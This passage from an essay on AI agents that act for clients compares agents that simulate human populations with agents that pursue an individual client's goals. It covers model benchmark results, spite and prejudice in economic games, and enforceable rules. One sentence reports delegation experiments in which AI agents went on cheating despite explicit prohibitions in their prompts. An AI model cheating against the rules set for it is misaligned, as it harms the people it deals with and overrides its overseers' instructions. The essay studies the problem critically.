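People's choices also contain mistakes. The researchers who ran the original call-centre experiment estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants weren't paying attention and chose between the two jobs at random. With one exception, the models that Saxena and colleagues tested showed very little inattention. A good simulation would reproduce the applicants' inattention, but an agent that applies for jobs on someone's behalf should pay attention to the offers. If a client wants the best-paid job but overlooks it, an agent that copies the client's choice fails to pursue the client's objective.

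To match its principal, an agent therefore has to work out what that person wants, which is much harder than describing a population. In one BehaviorBench test, Huang and colleagues gave models a person's first choices in several games and asked them to predict that person's first choice in another game. The best of the 20 models was off by an average of 24.8 points on a 0–100 scale, GPT-5.6 Sol by 25.5, and Claude Opus 5 by 25.8. Someone who always guessed 50 would be off by an average of 25 if people's choices were spread evenly over the scale. The real choices weren't spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to have learned little about individuals from their other games.

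Some of the error may be unavoidable, because one choice per game reveals little about a person and people aren't perfectly consistent. Either way, a short set of games would be a poor basis for setting up someone's agent.

In the same task, the models that best matched the spread of the group's choices were not the best at predicting individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the choices of the whole group, at 10.3, although chance alone would produce a distance of about 1.1. Its average error for individuals was 26.7, worse than that of several models that matched the group less well. A small model trained on social-science data came closest to the human distribution when simulating play, but it had the largest error of all 20 models when predicting individuals from their other games.

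A principal can more simply tell the agent what they want and correct its mistakes, which doesn't require the agent to resemble people in general. The experiments by Imas and Pan and their colleagues suggest that good instructions and a client who stays involved can change the outcome considerably.

### Spite, free-riding and prejudice

Copying the human distribution of behaviour would also copy its worst parts, such as spite in the ultimatum game and free-riding in the public goods game. A model trained to reproduce people's hiring or lending decisions would learn any prejudice in them. On this view, it is good that alignment training makes some human behaviour rarer in models, even if they become worse at predicting people.

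*AI Behavioral Science* notes that people's departures from pure self-interest sometimes reduce welfare and sometimes increase it. It suggests that removing a bias from an AI system may be much easier than removing it from everyday human judgement. If so, building the bias back in would waste an opportunity to avoid it.

A developer could copy only part of the human distribution, reproducing the spread in people's patience and attitudes to risk but not their willingness to treat a buyer worse because of race. Jo allows for this by defining distributional alignment as matching some reference distribution, which may be the human one or an ideal such as fairness.

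Prejudice should clearly be excluded from agents' objectives, but spite and selfishness are harder to judge. In the earlier $100 ultimatum game, the proposer offers everyone $40 only because enough responders would reject $1. If developers removed this "spite" from every agent, the offer would fall to $1. Free-riding in the public goods game is selfish and costs the other players more than the free-rider gains. Two sellers who refuse to fix prices are just as selfish, but their customers benefit. It therefore seems more sensible to limit particular acts, such as lying, discrimination and price-fixing, than to limit traits.

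Another reply is to match each agent to its client, within rules that apply to everyone, instead of copying the population. The client decides how hard to bargain, how much risk to take and how long to wait, while the rules forbid the agent to lie about a rival offer or turn away buyers because of their religion. Human agents often work this way. Agents then vary because their clients want different things, and no client gets a prejudiced agent by random draw.

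A line in the prompt would not be enough to enforce the rules, since explicit prohibitions usually didn't eliminate cheating in the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Software can enforce a spending limit, but it is much harder to write a program that detects a misleading sales pitch or a polite excuse for refusing a buyer.

If one company writes the rules for a widely used model, its judgement affects the whole market. The survey results for Gemma suggest that a model's representation of a typical human can reflect one part of the world, and a developer's view of acceptable bargaining could be just as regional. Rules that cover only serious harms would leave more room for clients to differ.

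Many clients will also leave most of the choices open. Their agents will fall back on the same defaults, so the market could remain uniform even if the model can follow unusual instructions. Picking a style at random for these clients would restore variety but give many of them an agent they wouldn't have chosen. Asking each client a few questions about the sale, such as whether they would rather wait a month or take $50 less, would add variety without this problem.
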